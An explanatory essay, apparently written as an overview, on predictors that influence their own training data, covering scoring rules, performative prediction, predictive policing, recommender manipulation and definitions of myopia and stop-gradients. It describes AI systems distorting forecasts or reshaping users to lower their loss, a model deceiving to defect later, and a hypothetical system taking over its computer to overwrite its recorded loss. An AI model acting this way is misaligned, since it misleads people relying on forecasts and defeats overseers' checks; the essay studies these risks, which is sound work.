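# When predictors change the data they are trained on, and when that is acceptable

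## How a prediction can reach the data it is scored on

A predictor is a system trained to output forecasts, or probabilities, that match what people later observe. Weather services use predictors for rain, property websites for sale prices, and news sites for which article a reader will click next. When people see a prediction and act on it, they can change the data used to score it. This often happens with house prices and news clicks, but the standard theory of training predictors assumes that their output has no effect on what happens, as with an eclipse.

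Economists and sociologists noticed the difficulty long before machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it through Merton, Morgenstern and Simon, who considered it a central issue in the method of social science. Morgenstern was the most pessimistic of the three. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), he held that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. The worry in AI safety is nearly the opposite, that a predictor's influence might improve its forecasts by making events easier to forecast, and that training might favour predictors that have this effect.

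### Scoring a forecast

Training needs a number that measures how far a prediction fell from what happened. This number is the loss, and training lowers it. For an event that either happens or does not, let *y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the predicted probability that it happens. Two losses are in wide use:

- squared error: (*p* − *y*)²
- log loss: −log *p* if the event happens, and −log(1 − *p*) if it does not

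If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, the squared error is 0.04 and the log loss (with natural logarithms) is about 0.22. If it stays dry, they are 0.64 and about 1.61. Squared error can't exceed 1, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

Both losses are strictly proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term as follows. Let Q be the probability distribution that the outcome really follows, let P be the one that the forecaster reports, and write S(P, Q) for the expected loss. The rule is proper if

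S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q therefore expects to do best by reporting Q, and under a strictly proper rule no other report does as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition with the sign reversed, since they treat scores as rewards, and they stress its practical point, which is that such a rule encourages forecasters to be careful and honest. Plenty of reasonable-looking scores fail the test. Under absolute error, |*p* − *y*|, someone who thinks rain 70% likely minimises the expected loss by announcing 100%.

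For squared error the guarantee takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss from reporting *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero when *p* = *q*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) measures how uncertain the event itself is. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event that is 90% likely, and 0 for a certainty. A forecaster who cannot affect the event cannot change this term.

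The definition of a proper scoring rule varies the report P while holding Q fixed, so it does not guarantee that an accurate report scores best when the report can change Q. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening if the forecaster announces it as certain, and a 50% chance under any other forecast. Under squared error, which is a strictly proper rule, the accurate forecast of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25. The forecast of certainty is inaccurate, because the event still fails to happen one time in ten, but its expected error is only 0.10, so it gets the better score.

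### Archives, live data and the independence assumption

A modern predictor has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program repeatedly runs the predictor on an example, computes the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that loss. How much the predictor can influence its training data depends on where the examples come from.

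When a system trains on a fixed archive, its predictions can't change the examples, which exist before training starts. If a half-trained system makes an absurd prediction for the rainfall on 3 March 2011, the record for 4 March doesn't change. In online training, people use the predictions during training, so new examples come from a world that those predictions have already affected.

Many commercial systems probably sit between the two. A firm trains a model on an archive, releases it, gathers new data while customers use it, and trains the next version on those data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change the environment, and the changed environment supplies the data for retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same loop as two alternating steps, in which the model is optimised and then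 the data shift once it is in use. So an archive keeps a predictor from influencing its own data only within a single round of training, and the archived records may already have been influenced by an earlier model.

The mathematics of training usually rests on the assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution, which machine-learning papers shorten to "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). Drawing marbles from an urn and putting each one back satisfies it: no draw alters the contents of the urn or the colour of the next marble. The probabilities with which different examples turn up are the training distribution, D. If the draws are independent, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, then minimising the average of a strictly proper loss over a sample should give a reasonably good estimate of the distribution behind it. Writing θ for the parameters and *z* for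 an example, the aim of training is to minimise

the expected value of loss(θ; *z*), with *z* drawn from D.

*Performative Prediction* observes that this formulation takes the process that generates the data to be immutable. Once predictions affect the data, the distribution depends on the parameters too, and the quantity becomes

the expected value of loss(θ; *z*), with *z* drawn from D(θ).

Researchers who study "performative prediction", meaning predictions that change what they predict, call this quantity the performative risk. The parameters θ now affect it through both the quality of the predictions and the data used to score them, so a change in θ can lower the risk by improving the predictions or by changing the data.

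This kind of influence violates both parts of the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, because later examples depend on earlier predictions and come from a changed distribution. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this auto-induced distributional shift and distinguishes it from shifts the predictor doesn't cause, such as the arrival of snow after a crash-prediction system has been trained on summer data. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of change. The mix of inputs may change, as when inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away from a news site. The relation between input and outcome may also change, as when exposure to a fake story makes the same reader more inclined to believe it, and presumably to click on it, later.

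### Three routes from output to data

*Within-instance influence* is the effect of a prediction on the event it predicts. For example, the property website Zillow publishes estimates of house sale prices, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites these estimates as directly affecting sale prices. A seller who sees the estimate for her house has a reason to ask for about that much. The influence can also push the outcome away from the prediction. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another one and so prevent the jam.

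*Cross-instance influence* is the effect of a prediction on later examples. A system that picks news articles by predicting clicks may, over some months, change what its readers like or which readers stay. Those changes affect the click data it collects later, even if each prediction has no effect on the click it is scored on.

Krueger and colleagues constructed an example of this small enough to work out by hand. At each step a predictor guesses two random numbers, A and B, which both have an average of zero, and its loss is the total squared error on the two guesses. The best guess for each is 0. But whenever the guess for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly 0 at the next step instead of having variance σ². B has variance 1, so guessing just over 0.5 for it raises the expected squared error on B from 1 to about 1.25, but lowers the expected squared error on A at the next step by σ². If σ²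 is more than about 0.25, a predictor that keeps guessing just over 0.5 for B accumulates a lower total loss than one that always guesses 0.

*Side channels* are paths that bypass the published prediction. Any running system produces other signals that people read, such as diagnostic logs, error reports and response times. For example, an engineer might see in the logs of a house-price model that its errors are concentrated in one rural district, and drop that district from the next batch of training data. This changes the training distribution even though nobody acted on a price estimate. A side channel may affect the present event or later ones.

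A more exotic example comes from the online discussion that gave this question its present form. In a comment on *Partial Agency*, a post by the AI researcher Abram Demski, Wei Dai suggested that a sufficiently capable system could output text that exploits a flaw in the program reading it, take over the computer and overwrite the recorded loss. Another commenter agreed that this was possible but would have been very surprised to see it, because a system with that aim would need an elaborate model of the machine it runs on. The example of the engineer with the logs doesn't assume that the system has such an aim or such a model.

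Distinguishing these routes matters because a remedy for one can leave another open. For example, myopia, which means giving weight only to the present answer and not to gains it could bring elsewhere, is meant to prevent cross-instance influence. It does not by itself stop a prediction from causing itself to come true.

### Influence, manipulation and incentives

Influence is any effect of a predictor's output on the data it learns from or is scored on, whether or not the effect helps the predictor. Krueger and colleagues mention a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and its crash predictions turn out false. This influence is large and is the purpose of the system, but it makes the predictions look worse.

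Manipulation is influence that training, or the predictor itself, selects *because* it lowers the loss. Unlike in ordinary speech, the term implies no blame here. The house-price estimates may pull sale prices towards themselves, and this may raise the model's measured accuracy, but if the model would have produced the same estimates without this benefit, this is only influence. It becomes manipulation if, for example, the model comes to favour round numbers because buyers and sellers settle on them more readily.

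Such a habit could arise in two ways. Training might strengthen parameters that happen to produce helpful effects, without the system representing those effects. Or the trained system might contain a model of how people respond to its outputs, and choose among outputs by their consequences. The two could look alike from outside for a long time.

A predictor can have an "incentive", as this literature uses the word, without wanting anything. When Demski writes that a training procedure incentivises predicting the data, he is describing which patterns in the network grow stronger as the parameters change. Krueger and colleagues instead call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, whether or not training ever finds it. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise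 *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually shows the behaviour. In their two-number problem, the incentive to guess high is present when σ² is large enough. But it may stay hidden if the training method corrects each guess using only that guess's own error, because the correction then doesn't reflect how guessing high reduces later error.

### The discussion of 2019

Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019) describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the current question, without regard to long-term consequences. His main concern was deception, because a system with nothing to gain later has no reason to behave well now in order to defect afterwards. In a comment on the post, he gave an example closer to prediction, in which a model is trained to imitate a human who can consult that same model. If the model were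 optimizing for future accuracy, it might answer the human's queries with a blank, because a human who gets no help is easier to predict than one whose behaviour depends on the model's replies.

Demski took up the idea on 27 September, in what he labelled "very rough intuitions". Three further posts, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, *Random Thoughts on Predict-O-Matic* and *Defining Myopia*, followed between 15 and 19 October, according to the *Myopia* page on LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place. Demski asked why training seems to produce systems that only change their beliefs to fit the facts. A loss measures only the mismatch between belief and fact, so changing the fact would remove the mismatch just as well.

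One commenter answered by pointing to the independence assumption. An algorithm that treats examples as unconnected cannot account for how one answer affects the next question, so it does not reward using that effect. Demski at first agreed. He then decided that the assumption was irrelevant, because his argument seemed to hold equally well for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that does not treat examples as independent draws.

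## The argument that predictors will make the world easier to predict

If the independence assumption doesn't settle the matter, something else has to explain why training would lead a predictor to correct its beliefs and leave the facts alone. The fear that nothing does rests on four premises:

1. A predictor's outputs affect data that later determine its score.
2. Some of these effects lower its later loss, because they make later events less uncertain.
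3. Training credits the earlier output with the later drop in loss, and so strengthens whatever produced that output.
4. The predictor can find such outputs, either by trial and error or by working out their consequences.

If all four hold, training will tend to produce a predictor that steers the world towards predictable outcomes, whether or not people want them.

The premise that outputs affect later data is easy to accept, at least for systems that people consult and then retrain. These effects may lower later loss or raise it, depending on the subject. A collision warning, for example, raises loss when it prevents the crash it predicted. The argument requires only that some effects lower loss, but the reduction must be large enough to make up for any accuracy the predictor sacrifices now to produce it.

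The premise about credit is the most disputed. Demski himself doubted that gradient descent would reward a model for predicting one example worse in order to do better on another, and much of the later work on myopia concerns whether he was right.

A predictor may also be unable to find the outputs that would make the world easier to predict. Trial and error works only if similar opportunities keep recurring, so it suits a news feed much better than a forecaster of national elections. Working out the consequences in advance requires a system to predict how events would differ depending on what it announces, which is harder than predicting the events. Krueger and colleagues give two reasons why a recommender might not drive away its less predictable users even if training rewarded it for doing so. It may be too hard to tell which recommendations would make those users leave, or the recommender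 may gain more from other changes, such as better predictions.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that there is a pressure toward predictability, not how strong it is. The phrase "whether or not people want" means only that the loss contains no term for people's wishes. In some cases, greater predictability is harmless or good.

### A two-round example

Suppose a city council is about to vote on a new stadium, and the vote is as uncertain as the toss of a fair coin. A week later, a second question asks whether a café beside the site will close by the end of the year. If the predictor gives the council vote its true probability of 0.5, the closure is a 50% matter too. But if it announces 0.72, the café's landlord decides to sell, and the closure becomes 98% likely. The councillors ignore the forecast, and in round 2 the predictor reports the true probability in either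 case. The expected log losses, with natural logarithms, are:

| | Honest report of 0.5 in round 1 | Distorted report of 0.72 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: the vote | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Round 2: the café | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Total, before rounding | 1.39 | 0.90 |

With the distorted report, the predictor's loss in round 1 is 0.33 if the council votes yes and 1.27 if it votes no, which averages 0.80. In round 2 its loss is usually only 0.02, but it is 3.91 in the 2% of cases where the café survives, so the average is 0.10. The predictor therefore gives up about 0.11 in round 1 and gains about 0.60 in round 2.

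A general condition follows from splitting the expected log loss into two parts, as the earlier algebra did for squared error. If the true probability is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected loss is H(*q*) + D(*q*, *p*), where

H(*q*) = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

H is the uncertainty of the event itself, and D is the penalty for misreporting it, which is zero when *p* = *q*. Distorting the first report lowers the total whenever D in round 1 is smaller than the fall in H in round 2. The example meets this condition easily. If the landlord's reaction stayed the same, the predictor could announce any probability up to just under 0.92 for the vote and still lower the total. With the report kept at 0.72, the total would fall as long as the closure became more than about 73% likely.

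The honest report is still the best one within each round, so a predictor that optimizes only for round 1 will announce 0.5. The distortion helps only if the training process or the predictor adds the scores from the two rounds together.

### Fitting the world to beliefs

Over the two questions, the distortion lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.45. The predictor had the correct odds for the vote but reported false ones, and it can forecast the café's closure confidently because its own earlier forecast caused the closure. Anyone who checks its record will see the improvement and probably conclude, wrongly, that it now models the city better.

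People usually consult a predictor to learn how things stand so that they can decide what to do. A builder who reads 72% and hires staff for the stadium has relied on a number that the predictor's own information did not support, and so has the landlord who decides to sell. The honest forecast would have served both of them better, although its total score is worse.

In *Partial Agency*, Demski accepts that a predictor which only adjusts its beliefs passes up chances to improve its score. He thinks we should want this, since the aim is "to make the map match the territory, not the other way around".

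Krueger and colleagues reach a similar view from an engineering perspective. They call it a form of cheating when a news recommender raises its accuracy by changing its readers, because the designers intended it to improve by particular means but the loss specified only the result. They consider it intractable in real settings to write the acceptable means into the loss, since the designers would have to assign a value to every possible strategy and side effect.

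People sometimes gain when events become more regular, as when trains start to keep to their timetable, so someone might reply that reducing uncertainty is itself a benefit. But the expected loss in round 2 would also have been 0.10 if the landlord's reaction had made the closure 2% likely and so saved the café. The calculation doesn't take into account which outcome is better for the owner, the customers or anyone else.

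### Predictive policing

Evidence that a system's outputs feed back into its data is easier to find than evidence that training selects outputs *because* they do. Predictive policing is an example of unplanned feedback. Police departments use software to decide where to send patrols, and officers record more crime in the places they patrol. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, points out that software trained on these records learns where police record crime, which may differ a lot from where it occurs.

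The group's Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors. The algorithm comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate at that place above a long-run background rate. Lum and Isaac divided Oakland, California, into cells 150 metres square and ran the algorithm on police records of drug crime there (Isaac 2018, *Human in the Loop*). For comparison, they used a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city to estimate how many drug users lived in each cell.

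The survey-based estimates showed drug use throughout Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in a few largely non-white and low-income districts. According to the American Mathematical Society, Lum and Isaac found about 200 times more drug arrests in these clusters than outside them. The algorithm targeted the areas where the records were concentrated, and under its recommendations Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. A second simulation gave patrols in a targeted cell an extra 20% chance of discovering further crimes that day and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the cells it had already chosen.

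*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically why this happens. It models the recorded crimes in two districts as red and black balls in an urn. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends one police officer to the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Districts with more recorded crime therefore get more visits, and only visits produce records.

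If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. Collecting more data therefore doesn't reveal that the districts are alike. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the share of visits going to the district with the higher rate approaches 100% over time. Allocating visits in proportion to crime would give that district only about 52%.

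With starting numbers and crime rates from the Oakland data, the right allocation between the two districts with the most records would have been 56.7% to the busiest one, but the simulated urn settled on 100%. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer went, and giving them half the weight brought the allocation closer to the right figure but not all the way. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's algorithm through 300 simulated years. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio.

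They propose discarding records in proportion to how likely officers were to visit the district. If officers go to district A 90% of the time and district B 10%, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes discovered in A and 10% of those from B. Districts with equal crime rates then keep equal numbers of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. With this filter, both the urn and the PredPol simulation moved to roughly the correct shares. The proof assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the paper acknowledges that real crime records are noisier and more skewed than this.

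PredPol objected to the Oakland study. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. Isaac answers that Oakland's drug crimes were useful because health surveys measure them independently. He also cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist offered the San Francisco police predictions of drug crime.

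Other critics said that people don't always take drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on the residence estimates, because the algorithm would make even representative records unrepresentative. This reply seems right, and the urn model supports it. A more serious limitation, which The Markup (2021) pointed out, is that the Oakland study used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. Few independent reviews of such software existed at that time, because the companies had not released their raw data.

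These simulations support the premise that outputs affect later data. They also show the data becoming more predictable, since an officer who always visits the same district will find crimes only there. But the urn model has no loss to reduce, and PredPol's fitting procedure adjusts its parameters to match past incidents. Neither compares patrol plans by how predictable they would make future records. In the terms set out earlier, this is influence without manipulation. The predictions also affect the records more than the crimes, so a police force can weaken the influence by changing which records it keeps.

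### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user, usually to get clicks or hold attention. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell claimed that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will change users' preferences, as well as learn them, so that users become more predictable and it can show them items they are likely to click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what evidence supports it.

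Recommenders could change people's tastes without any such selection. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses an algorithm that learns from its users' responses while assuming that their preferences never change. In the model, what the algorithm shows users does change their preferences, and the paper treats these changes as side effects. Such changes might make users more or less predictable.

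Russell's claim requires the system to favour certain changes in users because they bring engagement, so drift alone is not enough. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, describes a simulation in which this could happen. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and all the users began near 130°. Their tastes shifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users near 80° and 270° chose less randomly than those in between, so a recommender could get more engagement out of them.

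The experimenters trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A third also optimised over the whole interaction, but its objective gave weight to how well its recommendations would suit two other sets of tastes, the user's initial tastes and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the average cumulative scores when each recommender trained directly on the simulated users.

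| | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, with added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by the user's tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Same items, by the user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Same items, by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimized for long-term engagement got clearly the most engagement, by moving users into one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had about zero value to them. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction but less strongly, so limiting a system to immediate rewards reduced the shift without preventing it. The added terms kept tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but reduced engagement by about 30%.

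The experiment is limited evidence for Russell's claim because the experimenters built in the incentive. They deliberately made some tastes more predictable than others, and they say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment does show that the premises can all be true together, and that a standard training method will then produce the manipulation without anyone specifying it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

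Krueger and colleagues ran a simulation that separates drift from selection more cleanly. In their simulated news service, the choice of articles affects what readers like and which readers return. Both already shifted under ordinary training. They then added an outer procedure that trained 20 recommenders in parallel and periodically replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy improved faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

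Both set-ups used the same simulated readers, so the extra shift came from the outer procedure. The higher accuracy alone might explain part of it, but the paper also compares recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with the outer procedure changed their readers more than those without it when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. So only fairly good predictors seem to have exploited the opportunity, which fits the premise that a system must first be able to find the useful outputs.

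The same separation would be hard to make on a real platform. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes that when a recommender keeps learning from its users, an observer can't easily tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has led them to behave in ways that raise its score. All three would look like better predictions. The simulations get around this by comparing the same users under different recommenders, which an outside researcher with only a platform's click records can't do.

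### AI forecasters in use

Recommenders predict clicks, and PredPol predicted recorded crimes. General forecasting systems, which answer questions about politics, business and war with explicit probabilities, have improved quickly since 2025. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027.

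The gap closed sooner than that, at least on some measures. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its evolving set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that tournament results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

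People already act on these forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers. Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector, and has worked for the British government. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks AI forecasting probably already has a small effect on financial markets, because some of Mantic's customers use it when they trade. Another start-up, FutureSearch, uses its own system's forecasts to place bets on Kalshi, a prediction market. So the premise that outputs affect later data probably holds for these systems, although the effect may still be slight.

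According to Hindustan Times, the start-ups train their systems partly by wiping a system's memory, giving it a snapshot of past data and having it forecast events whose outcomes they already know, so that they can learn from its mistakes. The forecasts can't change those outcomes, so distorting a forecast gains nothing. In live markets, by contrast, a firm that kept whichever version of its system earned the most would be selecting partly for any influence the forecasts had on prices or events, perhaps without realising it.

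These systems also seem to be weaker at the reasoning that deliberate manipulation would need. To choose a forecast for its effects, a system must estimate what will happen if it announces 72% and what will happen if it announces 50%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article appeared. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions but would improve gradually.

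## What it means for a predictor to be myopic

Hubinger informally describes a myopic system as one that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it. This description seems to rule out the distorted stadium forecast, because the café is a different question.

But the description doesn't say what makes an answer "best". If the best answer is the one that leads to the lowest loss, the predictor's choice still depends on any effects its answer has before scoring. Demski raised a related problem in a comment on evhub's post. He wrote that a system that looked only one second ahead would consume all the world's resources in half a second if that helped it during the next half second. He asked how short the window would have to be to rule out anything like this.

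### Weights on rewards

In October 2019 Demski proposed a more exact way to write down how far ahead a decision looks. Number the decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a reward follow each one. For a predictor, reward *i* is simply minus the loss on question *i*. A *generalised objective* gives every decision *n* its own function f_n, where f_n(*i*) is the weight that decision *n* gives to reward *i*. Decision *n* then tries to maximise

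f_n(1)·r_1 + f_n(2)·r_2 + f_n(3)·r_3 + …

An ordinary objective uses the same list of weights for every decision. Here each decision can have its own list, so the sequence of decisions need not maximise any single quantity.

Under *absolute myopia*, f_n(*i*) is 1 when *i* = *n* and 0 otherwise, so only a decision's own reward counts toward it. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which Hubinger co-wrote, calls this time-limited myopia and describes it as a time discount rate of zero. This means that γ, the factor by which a learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay, is 0, so rewards after the present step don't count.

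In the two-round example, let *w* be the weight the predictor gives the second round when making its first decision. The weighted loss is 0.69 + 0.69*w* for the honest report and 0.80 + 0.10*w* for the distorted one. The distorted report has the lower loss when *w* is above about 0.18. With absolute myopia, *w* is 0, so the honest report's loss is lower by 0.11. In the second decision, the predictor counts only the loss on the café, so it reports the true probability there too.

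Even a small weight on the later loss can give a predictor an incentive to misreport. Suppose the landlord responded gradually, so that the later loss fell by 0.01 for every percentage point added to the first forecast. Misreporting a 50% chance by a small amount ε raises the expected log loss on that forecast by only about 2ε², so the first points of exaggeration add very little loss. A predictor with *w* = 0.1 would do best by announcing about 52.5%, and only a weight of exactly zero removes the incentive in every case of this kind.

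### Dynamic consistency

Demski also suggested a broader definition, under which an objective is myopic if f_n(*i*) cannot be written as a function of *i* alone. This means that how much the same rewards are worth relative to each other depends on when the decision is made. If their relative worth stays the same across decision times, the objective is *dynamically consistent*.

Exponential discounting gives a reward the weight γ^(*i*−*n*). Multiplying all the weights in one decision by the same positive number doesn't change which option is preferred, so the weights γ^*i*, which don't depend on *n*, give the same preferences. Exponential discounting is therefore consistent for any γ above 0, even when it is steep.

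Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward by 1/(1 + delay), can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose an agent can have 10 points at step 5 or 15 points at step 6. At step 1, these are worth 10/5 = 2 and 15/6 = 2.5, so the agent plans to wait. At step 5, they are worth 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10 points.

The table shows how four weightings apply to the first forecast in the two-round example. The last column shows how each weighting applies over a long series of questions.

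| Weighting | Weight on round 2 | Weighted loss, honest | Weighted loss, distorted | Myopic in the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 0 | 0.69 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Exponential, γ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.81 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.85 | Yes |
| All rounds equal | 1 | 1.39 | 0.90 | No |

The broad definition is a poor guide to which predictors will distort their forecasts. It includes the hyperbolic predictor, which distorts its forecast, and excludes the steep exponential one, which doesn't do so here. An objective that counted only the *next* reward at each decision would also be myopic in the broad sense, and it would lead to distortion more readily than any of the four.

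Inconsistency may also be unstable. The hyperbolic agent at step 1 would like to stop itself from taking the 10 points at step 5, and Demski expected many systems to modify themselves to become more consistent. An absolutely myopic predictor has no such motive, because constraining its later decisions would only benefit it in later rounds. In *Myopia Mythology* (2025), he writes that something with no concern for the future won't fight the changes people make to it. He thinks the most harmful agents fall in the middle, short-sighted enough to burn the planet for a short-term gain but far-sighted enough to seize the opportunity. He presents this more as mythology than as argument, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which a little foresight is enough to make distortion worthwhile.

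### What each decision assumes about the others

Weights don't fully determine behaviour, because each decision also depends on assumptions about the others. Demski wanted each decision to be roughly the best response to the others, taking earlier decisions as given. He wanted to exclude bargaining between decisions, because it would make them act together like one far-sighted agent.

*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the difficulty with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 points in the next. An absolutely myopic agent should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor was the same system and must have made the same choice. It would then expect a total of −9 points in the present episode if it presses and 0 if it doesn't, so it would refrain even though it cares only about the present episode.

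The same reasoning could lead a predictor to distort. If each distortion lowered the score by 0.11 in its own round and raised it by 0.60 in the next, a predictor that treated its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's would expect a net gain of 0.49 from distorting. Uncertainty about the current time step can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button took the 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thought it had more than a 10% chance of being one of those agents would not press it.

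The post therefore proposes a second requirement, which it calls "dumb decision theory". An agent with this property always tries to cheat on such deals and never doubts which step it is at. Absolute myopia prevents cross-instance manipulation only if the predictor also reasons in roughly this way.

### Stop-gradients

Another definition concerns which route, the prediction or the data, a predictor uses to lower its loss. Each route can have its own symbol:

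L(*a*, *b*) = the expected value of loss(*a*; *z*), with *z* drawn from D(*b*).

The performative risk is then L(θ, θ). With a *stop-gradient*, the training program computes how L changes with *a* while treating *b* as a constant. It adjusts θ accordingly, lets the data change, and repeats. The data can still respond to the predictor, but the program never adjusts θ to get that response.

In the two-round example, the slope of the total loss with respect to the first report *p* is

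(*p* − 0.5)/(*p*(1 − *p*)) + the change in the café's loss per unit of *p*.

A stop-gradient removes the second term. The first term is zero only at *p* = 0.5, so training moves the report to 0.5, its honest value, however much the landlord's reaction would have helped the predictor.

*Partial Agency* calls the prediction the "legitimate" channel and the influence on other examples the "illegitimate" one. It compares the arrangement to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies, treated as fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight can win more often, because opponents expect it and swerve. Equilibrium reasoning leaves out this advantage, just as a stop-gradient leaves out the influence on the data.

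Demski first equated stop-gradients with myopia, but conceded in the comments that they are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition. The difference appears when a forecast affects the event it predicts. Take the earlier example of an event that is 90% likely if the predictor announces it as certain and 50% likely otherwise. An absolutely myopic predictor announces certainty, because that has the lower expected loss in the present round. Training with a stop-gradient holds the 90% fixed and lowers the forecast towards it. The true probability then drops to 50%, and the forecast falls towards 50% too. Weights on rewards cannot express the stop-gradient's restriction, which matters most for self-fulfilling predictions.

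The stop-gradient Hubinger had in mind was inside the trained system. A system that searches its model of the world for good actions might be unable to use effects that pass through some part of that model. In his post, Hubinger argues that this may be fairly common, because any agent with preferences about the world has reason to make its beliefs match the world, but no reason to change the world to match its beliefs. He also points out that the restriction may not carry over to what the search produces. A myopic system asked to write a forecasting program might write one that adds up its losses over many rounds. He suggests that an overseer check that every policy the system produces has the same stop-gradient.

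### Declining free improvements

Demski also tried a definition broad enough to cover both kinds of restraint. Under this definition, a system is myopic if it declines certain *Pareto improvements*, which are changes that raise at least one reward and lower none.

Suppose the predictor can express its honest forecast for the council vote as "50%" or "evens", and the landlord sells only after reading "evens". Both wordings have the same loss in round 1, but "evens" makes round 2 much easier to predict. An absolutely myopic predictor has no reason to prefer either wording, though it might use "evens" by accident or habit. A predictor that reliably chose "evens" for its effect on round 2 would be taking the Pareto improvement, so it would not be myopic in this respect.

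Demski reasoned that a system that took every Pareto improvement would have to behave as if it had one fixed list of weights, so an inconsistent system must miss some Pareto improvements. The definition also covers a predictor that does not choose strategically among self-fulfilling predictions. Generalised objectives can't describe such a predictor.

Demski was not satisfied with the Pareto definition, because it describes only what a system fails to do. A generalised objective describes the aim of each decision, even if those aims don't fit together. A system can fail to make improvements for many reasons, such as announcing random numbers or not having learned yet how the landlord reacts. Demski thought that a proper definition would have to take account of what a system learns.

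### Independent examples and memory

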